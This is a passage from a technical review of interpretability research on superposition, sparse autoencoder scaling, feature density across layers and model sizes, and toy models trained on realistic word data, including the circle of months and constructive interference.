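The forecast of a billion latents depends on larger dictionaries continuing to find new features at the same rate. Michaud and colleagues describe how this could fail. An SAE can cover a feature manifold, such as the circle described earlier, with ever more latents. If each extra latent reduces the SAE's loss a little, dividing a common manifold further may reduce the loss more than finding another rare feature.

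Their model, adapted from work by Brill on neural networks in general, treats training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. The feature of rank i is present with frequency

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

and when it has n latents, its contribution to the loss whenever it is present is

L(n) = n^−β

A large α means frequency falls quickly with rank. When β is small, adding latents to a manifold keeps reducing its loss, but slowly. At β = 0.05, for example, doubling a manifold's latents reduces its loss by only 3.4%, however many it already has.

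Giving feature i one more latent reduces the expected loss by about β pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would help. It follows that

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The outcome depends on whether γ is above or below 1. If β is larger than α, γ is below 1, and the number of features that receive at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of discovered features D then grows only as

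D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents cover about five times as many features. If the last feature covered has one latent, a million latents cover about 7,500 features and 100 million cover about 190,000. The most common feature takes up about a third of the latents in both cases.

A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and each of the others needs just one latent. With α at 0.5 and β much smaller, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A hand calculation with β at 0.05 gives the same figure. When the manifold already has 97 million latents, adding another reduces the loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same reduction the SAE gets from discovering the feature of rank 2.9 million.

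Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime, because they know neither α nor β for those SAEs. Their values for β come from SAEs trained on artificial spheres. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling with 10,000 latents. When that distance varied, the loss soon stopped falling, as it did on circles. They consider variable distance more realistic, and call this result probably the strongest argument against real SAEs being in this regime.

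Their values for α are less secure. They take α to be between 0.5 and 0.7 from the Gemma Scope slopes, but, as noted earlier, those slopes imply a negative α under their own formula. Taken at face value, a negative α would put the SAEs in the harmless regime, because β is always positive. However, covering a manifold gives many latents similar densities, which would itself make the slope shallower, so a shallow slope is compatible with either regime. The α values they infer from language model scaling laws, 0.07 and 0.34, would make the problem milder. With β at 0.05, ten times as many latents would find between six and ten times as many features.

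The results for Claude 3 Sonnet do not settle the matter either, although they rule out some combinations. The frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^−(1+α) in the harmless regime and as N^−(1+β) in the other. Templeton and colleagues found that it fell roughly as 1/N. This fits an α near zero, with new features appearing steadily, and a β near zero, with most new latents used on manifolds, equally well. It does not fit an α of 0.5 in the harmless regime, where an elevenfold increase in latents would lower the frequency almost fortyfold.

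Michaud and colleagues also looked for covered manifolds directly. Latents that divide up a small manifold should have neighbours pointing in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such close neighbours. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. In the image model InceptionV1, many more latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates rather than parts of a manifold. The Gemma result is good evidence against finely divided circles but weaker evidence against higher-dimensional manifolds, because even 10,000 latents scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions would typically have a nearest neighbour at a cosine of only about 0.94.

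### Differences between layers

L0 would show which layers have more active features if SAEs at every layer reconstructed activations equally well, but most published collections fix L0 instead. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that pulls L0 towards a chosen target, and used the same targets at every depth and for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A second penalty removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Their density histograms show mostly rare latents at every depth and size, largely because of how the SAEs were trained. Such a collection could not show the rise in dense latents that Sun and colleagues saw in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B.

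With L0 fixed, reconstruction quality can still vary between layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The "millions" in the title is the total number of latents across SAEs. The smaller model's SAEs have 5.5 million latents in total (28 layers, three SAEs per layer and 65,536 latents per SAE), and a feature that persists from layer to layer can be counted many times.

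He and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, using target L0s of 80 and 160, and measured how much of its performance remained. In the smaller model's residual stream, most of the performance remained in the first two layers, much less in layers 2 to 4, and gradually more in deeper layers. They suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage where features are more strongly mixed. If so, those layers would need the highest L0 to reach the same quality. But performance also depends on how sensitive later layers are to particular errors, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that more features are active there.

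The variance explained was substantial at nearly every layer, and doubling L0 hardly changed it on average. Comparing layers by their L0 at equal variance explained is therefore fragile, because a small difference in accuracy between two layers would correspond to a very large difference in L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an elbow near an L0 of 200 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. Together with the minimum near 200 in layer 12, this suggests little change between those two layers.

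*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) treated the dictionary directions of Gemma 2 2B's SAEs as a cloud of points and measured its variance along each of its 100 largest principal components. The variance fell roughly as a power of the component's rank, with exponents of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. The first component therefore has about three times the variance of the hundredth at layer 0, and about nine times at layer 12. The variance is more concentrated in a few directions in the middle of the network, which Li and colleagues think may indicate that middle layers compress information.

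The difference between layers 0 and 12 is smaller than the slopes make it look. A spectrum's effective dimension is the number of equal components that would give the same spread. For these 100 components, the slopes imply an effective dimension of about 93 at layer 0 and 71 at layer 12. Every latent also counts equally in the cloud, whether it is active on one token in ten or one in a million, so a few large families of similar latents could steepen the slope without affecting the typical token.

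Li and colleagues found such families. At layer 12, latents active in the same passages tended to have similar directions, and those for code and mathematics lay in a different region from those for English prose. The link between similar directions and joint activity was weaker at layer 0. The toy networks, by contrast, kept features that occur together at right angles when they had enough dimensions. If the latents reflect the network's features, some of the overlap in the middle layers is between features that are active together, where it causes the most interference.

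Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe how activations vary locally. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was much lower than the number of dimensions in a layer. It need not rise or fall with the number of active features (L0). If each token activates exactly one of 100 yes-or-no features with perpendicular directions, L0 is 1 and the activations spread over about 100 dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension is zero because they are separate points. If every token's activation lies on a circle, and two of 100 latents are active at each point on it, L0 is 2 and the intrinsic dimension is 1.

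Which layers look unusual depends on the measure. Layers 2 to 4 stand out in He and colleagues' performance test, and the middle layers stand out in the spectrum of directions. Deng and colleagues found activations sparsest in the first and final layers, whereas Gemma's final layers have the largest share of dense latents. These results come from different models, so some of the differences may be real variation between networks. The measures also capture different properties, and none establishes a general profile of feature density by layer.

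### Larger networks

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, with L0 fixed at 32. On larger models, an SAE needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. Larger models may therefore have more features, more active features per token, or more structure that an SAE cannot represent. An experiment at a single L0 cannot distinguish these explanations.

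Neurons can be compared without relying on a dictionary. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues counted neurons that recur across independently trained models, which they call Rosetta Neurons. They ran pairs of similarly sized language models on the same roughly 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the other's most highly correlated partner.

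The models came from four families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about 60%. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters had exponents in the same range.

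Dravid and colleagues ran several checks on whether the method itself could have produced this pattern. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend with size. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that the inputs no longer lined up, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Looser matching rules produced more pairs but left the exponent in a narrow range below 1. To separate the effect of size from that of training, they compared pairs of Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens. The exponent reached about 0.69 after 52 billion tokens and hardly changed after that. By the end of training, 17% of the neurons in the smallest model had a match, compared with 5% in a model with 32 times as many neurons.

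The matching neurons also became more selective as models grew. In language models, the researchers compared the vector each neuron writes with the output direction of every token in the vocabulary, and measured the kurtosis of the resulting scores. High kurtosis means the neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size for matching neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. In vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the images that most activated each neuron showed one coherent feature. The share of neurons judged coherent rose with model size for matching neurons and fell for the others. Matching neurons in larger language models also responded more to code and mathematics. One distinguished JavaScript from other languages in a collection of code almost perfectly.

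Dravid and colleagues explain these results with a model in which networks have limited capacity to represent features cleanly. A feature's importance falls with its rank as r^−b, and the benefit of representing it more cleanly shrinks as it becomes cleaner. The number of features clean enough to recur across networks then grows as the 1/b power of the number of neurons, so the measured exponents correspond to values of b between about 1.4 and 2. Less important features stay mixed, in ways that differ between networks.

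The finding that matches become a smaller share of neurons is well supported, but the conclusion that the remaining neurons are mostly mixtures is less so. A neuron with one clear meaning can lack a match because the other model has no neuron for the same thing, which becomes more likely as models learn more specialised features. A neuron that works mainly through later layers may also have no clear effect on particular tokens, which would give it a kurtosis near zero. Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles have one main job would be hard to reconcile with a large and growing population of mixtures, although the two studies define a single job differently. Neither recurrence nor selectivity measures density, so this work does not show whether features become rarer as networks grow.

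### Density at frontier scale

For the largest models, even the number of features is unknown. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They expected that a complete search of every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, and the rest could include many features that no latent represents. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. As of late 2026, both models are several generations old.

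The missing features' effect on density depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. The earlier Zipf example had a million features, the most common of which was active on half of all tokens. The table extends that example to a billion features.

| Exponent s | Active features per token, a million features | Active features per token, a billion features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 104 | 834 |
| 1.0 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
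| 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

With an exponent of 1, a thousand times as many features would add only three or four active features to the average token, and the compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed would roughly double. With an exponent of 0.7, the undiscovered features would account for most of the activity on every token. Published slopes for SAE latents cover most of this range, but they are least reliable for the rarest latents, which are the ones needed to extrapolate the curve.

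## Toy models trained on more realistic data

Researchers later trained the toy model on data that more closely matched the measurements in earlier sections, with thousands of features, unequal frequencies and correlations, and checked which of the original results still held.

### How many features a layer stores

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) kept the features independent and equally frequent but used 10,000 of them. All the features were equally important, and each active feature took a random value between 0 and 2. They varied the network's width, m, and the average number of active features, E.

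In a narrow network, some features had directions of normal length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The network still stored more features than it had dimensions. As the width grew, more features had directions of normal length, until all of them did. With 50 features active on average, this happened at a width of about 350.

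The split comes from a balance between two costs. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, proportional to its density p. Storing it adds interference to every other stored feature, so the total interference grows with the square of the number stored. If the network stores r of its n features and p is small, the total squared error is roughly

(2/3) p² r² log(1/p) / m + (4/3) p (n − r)

The first term is the interference and the second is the cost of the dropped features. The sum is smallest at

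r = m / (p log(1/p))

This is the compressed-sensing estimate from the first section, derived here from what training rewards instead of what a decoder could recover. The formula predicts that the network stores all n features once its width reaches E log(n/E), which is about 265 for the example above. The observed width was 350. The formula also implies that the number of features stored per dimension is the same at every width below this threshold, but in the trained networks it was highest near the transition.

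By the same formula, storing a million equally frequent features would take about 220 dimensions if 20 were active on an average token, and about 1,700 if 200 were. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, which would be enough in both cases. With a billion features and 200 active, the estimate rises to about 3,100, so the model would have to drop some features. The experiment shows that these estimates could easily be off by a third, and real features are neither equally frequent nor independent.

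Guo and colleagues also tested a simple kind of dependence between features. They kept E at 20 but made the number of active features vary more from input to input, so features tended to be active on the same inputs. If features were independent, this number would have a variance of about 20. Raising the variance to 200 increases the average number of pairs active together from 200 to 290. The two phases remained, but the network needed more width to store everything, and its error at a given width increased. Average activity alone therefore does not determine how many features the network stores. The trend must eventually reverse, because if all the features were always active together, a single direction could indicate that they were all present.

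### Unequal frequencies

In other experiments, Guo and colleagues let density fall with rank i as 1/iˢ, the power law used earlier for the densities of SAE latents. When density fell more steeply, the total error was lower, because the network gave frequent features more room, which reduced their interference. But the width needed to store every feature was greater, because the rarest features were the last to be worth storing. The compressed-sensing estimate suggested that skewed densities make features easier to store, which seems right for most of the activity but wrong for the rarest features.

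The division into stored and dropped features was clear only up to an exponent of about 1. At an exponent of 2, the directions shortened steadily with rank, and no boundary separated the two groups. Published slopes for SAE latents fall on both sides of 1, so a language model might not have a sharp boundary either.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, controlled the amount of superposition in toy networks by changing their weight decay, a common training step that shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. With weight decay, the networks stored mainly the most frequent features and ignored the rest, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. When the training step instead pushed each feature's vector towards a length of 1, the networks stored all the features in overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition.

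Under weak superposition, the error is close to the dropped features' combined density times their average squared value, so it depends directly on the frequency curve. If 1,000 features follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 and a network stores only the 50 most frequent, the dropped features account for 40% of all activity. Storing 100 lowers this to 31%. With an exponent of 1.5, the two figures are 9% and 5%. When the exponent s is above 1 and the number of features is very large, the error falls with width m in proportion to 1/m^(s−1).

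Under strong superposition, the frequency curve matters much less. The error fell roughly as 1/m, so doubling the width m roughly halved it, whether density fell exponentially, linearly or as a moderate power of rank. This is because interference is proportional to the average squared cosine between directions, which cannot be much below 1/m when directions greatly outnumber dimensions. The rule changed only when the exponent s of the power law exceeded about 1.5. Rarer features with larger overlaps then dominated the error, which fell as 1/m^(2(s−1)). Liu and colleagues explain the two extremes but observed the switch between them without deriving it. Word frequencies have an exponent near 1, well inside the range where the frequency curve makes little difference.

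### Recovering features with unequal frequencies

An SAE can fail to find rare features that a network stores. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) tested several recovery methods, including SAEs, on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and exactly three active at a time. All the features were equally likely to be active in one version of the data, while their frequencies and strengths followed Zipf's law in the other. Each method's score is the average correlation between its learned features and the true features they are matched to, so a perfect method scores 1. The table gives approximate best scores.

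| Given in advance | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| True feature values | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True directions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

Skewed frequencies helped when the researchers supplied either the values or the directions, and hurt when a method had to learn both, as an SAE trained on a language model must. A likely reason they hurt is that a method needs examples to find a direction, and rare features provide few. If the three active features are drawn one after another in proportion to their Zipf weights, the rarest feature is active on about one input in 15, compared with about one in five when all features are equally likely.

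The size of the effect probably does not carry over to real networks, because the average density in this data is 19%, far above that of most SAE latents. The rarest features are also the weakest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of strength. A generator by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would allow a cleaner test because it sets frequency, strength and correlation separately. It draws one Gaussian number per feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers, and turns a feature on when its number exceeds a threshold that gives the desired density. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version with 16,384 features, Zipf-like frequencies and hierarchies four levels deep.

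### Words in place of invented features

Prieto and colleagues took both the frequencies and the correlations from real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing prepositions and other very common words. Each input covers 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) and has one entry for each of the 10,000 words, equal to 1 if the word appears in those records and 0 otherwise. This format, called a bag of words, ignores word order.

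The network is the toy model's ReLU autoencoder, trained on 1.6 million of these inputs. Every run of 20 records is an input, so neighbouring inputs share 19 records. The data therefore contain much less independent text than 1.6 million separate inputs would. As in the toy model, the researchers know every feature and when it is active.

### When interference helps

Before the ReLU, the network's reading of feature i is

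|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The original account treats this sum as an error for the network to minimise or filter out. Prieto and colleagues show that it can also supply part of the correct answer, which they call constructive interference.

The simplest case is McGrath's arrangement from the first section, in which the network estimates each of two features as the average of both. If the two features are always active together with the same value, both estimates are exact without a ReLU, even though half of each estimate comes from the other feature.

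Shi and colleagues give a general formula for the average error of a linear readout, for features measured from their average values:

error = tr((M − I) Σ (M − I)ᵀ)

Entry Mᵢⱼ is the amount of feature j in the reading of feature i, and I is the ideal case in which each reading contains only its own feature. Σ is the features' covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together, and tr sums the diagonal entries. In the two-feature case, every entry of M is one half, far from the ideal, but the error is zero because the two features never differ. If the features together vary along at most m directions, a network with m dimensions can reconstruct all of them exactly in this way.

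Constructive interference also allows smaller weights. To filter out interference with a ReLU, the network needs a direction of length about 1 for each stored feature, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. If it projects the data onto their m main directions of variation, the squared lengths add up to m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the first sum is about ten times the second. The two solutions also differ in accuracy, because real text varies in more than m directions and the projection loses any variation outside the m it keeps.

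In the trained networks, Prieto and colleagues found constructive interference and filtering together, sometimes for the same word. "Beatles" is too rare to get a nearly dedicated dimension, and the network barely reconstructs it when it is the only word in the input. In 81% of the held-out inputs that contain "Beatles", the network reconstructed it better with the real context than alone, because related words such as the band members' surnames add to its reading. When the related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading. "Christmas" had a reading of only 0.2 by itself, where 1 would be correct, and words such as "December" contributed the rest. Because of this dependence on context, the network reads a word poorly when it appears in an unusual one.

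This makes density harder to measure. In such a network, the activation along the "Beatles" direction depends on both the word itself and the words that usually appear with it. Counting how often the activation exceeds a low threshold could therefore overestimate how often the word occurs.

### Narrow layers and weight decay

Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 features arranged in a cycle, where neighbours tend to be active together, to see when each mechanism appears. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in a circle, much as a linear network did. From six to ten dimensions, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the original toy model. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs, and features on opposite sides of the cycle are rarely active together. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

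The text networks changed with width in a similar way. At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports terms or personal names, formed clear clusters of similar directions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but became clear again when the researchers added weight decay. Liu and colleagues had used weight decay to make networks drop rare features. This difference probably comes from the data. When features are independent, networks shrink their weights mainly by dropping features, but correlated features can share directions instead.

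A network can arrange features by meaning without recovering each one accurately. Prieto and colleagues found that even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still clustered by meaning. The network had placed these words near related ones but stored little that was specific to each. A concept's direction being close to those of related concepts is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the concept itself.

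The researchers also tested which words a linear decoder could read with a score of at least 0.5 in a network with 800 dimensions. It could read the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 reached that score only with the ReLU, and the remaining 5,405 presumably fell short with either decoder. Most of the words that the network stored therefore relied on filtering, as in the original toy model. The 522 may not all be cases of constructive interference, because a linear decoder can also read a word that has a dimension almost to itself, and the network had enough dimensions for each of the 522 to have one.

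### The circle of months

The months show constructive interference more clearly. Their circle is already present in the data. When Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the entries for the 12 months, the first two components formed a circle. The directions that a network with 1,000 dimensions learned for the months also formed a circle. No two of these directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance.

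Seasonal words lie near the months they accompany, so "December" raises the network's readout for "Christmas". If a passage mentions every month, as a table of dates might, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. In wider networks, the months move towards right angles to one another and no longer form a circle. The first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, keep their ordered arrangement at widths where the months have lost theirs.

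Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer to list, at each position, the words that had appeared so far. Its residual stream contained both the clusters and the circle. But the model was trained to reproduce a bag of words, so the result does not show that training on next-token prediction produces the same structures.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from the fact that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. The circle remained in word embeddings of moderate dimension even after they removed every sentence containing two months. They prove that this is expected when a hidden variable controls which words occur together. The time of year could be such a variable, since it would still link each month to words such as "snow"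 or "harvest". The circle therefore doesn't require the months themselves to occur together. This weakens the proposed test for presence-coding features, which checks whether an arrangement follows how often the features occur together.

### Words as stand-ins for features

Words are convenient features because their presence is easy to check, but a word can have several meanings. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports 19,115 occurrences of "may" in a lower-case sample of Wikipedia, about six times the count for other months. Only 3,129 of these (16.4%) passed a simple test for whether the word meant the month. Keeping only those improved the match between predicted and measured geometry from 0.90 to 0.96. Capitalization would distinguish most uses of the month from the verb, but it does not separate the meanings of a word like "bank". If a language model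 has a feature for each meaning, the word's density is the combined density of several features, and its correlations are a mixture of theirs.

Bags of words also omit some of the complications described in earlier sections. Each entry is 0 or 1, so all active features have the same strength. The researchers removed the most common words, which would have been the densest features. The loss weights every word equally, whereas some features are more useful to a language model than others.

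The 20-record window matters most when comparing the experiment with language models. Prieto and colleagues found that longer windows contain more active words, need fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance, and let a linear decoder account for more of the reconstruction. A 20-record window covers far more text than a single token, so the experiment probably overstates how much the features active on one token reinforce each other. It may be a better guide to features that represent topics and other context, which stay active across whole passages.

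### Which results need independence

Some of the original results depend on features being nearly independent, including the findings that features active at the same time tend not to overlap and that overlapping features need a nonlinear readout. When features are correlated, overlap is not necessarily harmful. A linear decoder recovers at most half the variance of two independent features that share a dimension, but it recovered nearly all the variance of the overlapping months.

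The formula for the number of stored features holds only when few features are active at once and they are nearly independent. It describes the average error over typical inputs, and correlations change which inputs are typical. A guarantee for every possible combination of k active features is harder to achieve. Shi and colleagues report that it requires a width nearly proportional to k² with a single linear readout, and roughly proportional to k with a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation. With 200 active features, the difference between these widths could be very large.

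Low density is nearly enough for the more basic result that a network gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Guo and colleagues show this by starting with a network that gives each feature its own dimension, then adding another feature opposite one of the existing ones. The gain is roughly proportional to the added feature's density, and the loss is proportional to how often the two features are active together. Strong correlation can cancel the gain, as in the earlier two-feature calculation, but in a network with thousands of features, the added feature can be paired with many others that are less correlated with it.

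The finding that holds most widely is that networks prioritize frequent features. It appeared with independent features at several exponents, under weak and strong superposition, and in real text, where a linear decoder could recover only the most common words. It assumes that features are equally important when active. If they are, the features that a narrow network is most likely to drop are also the ones that an SAE is most likely to miss.
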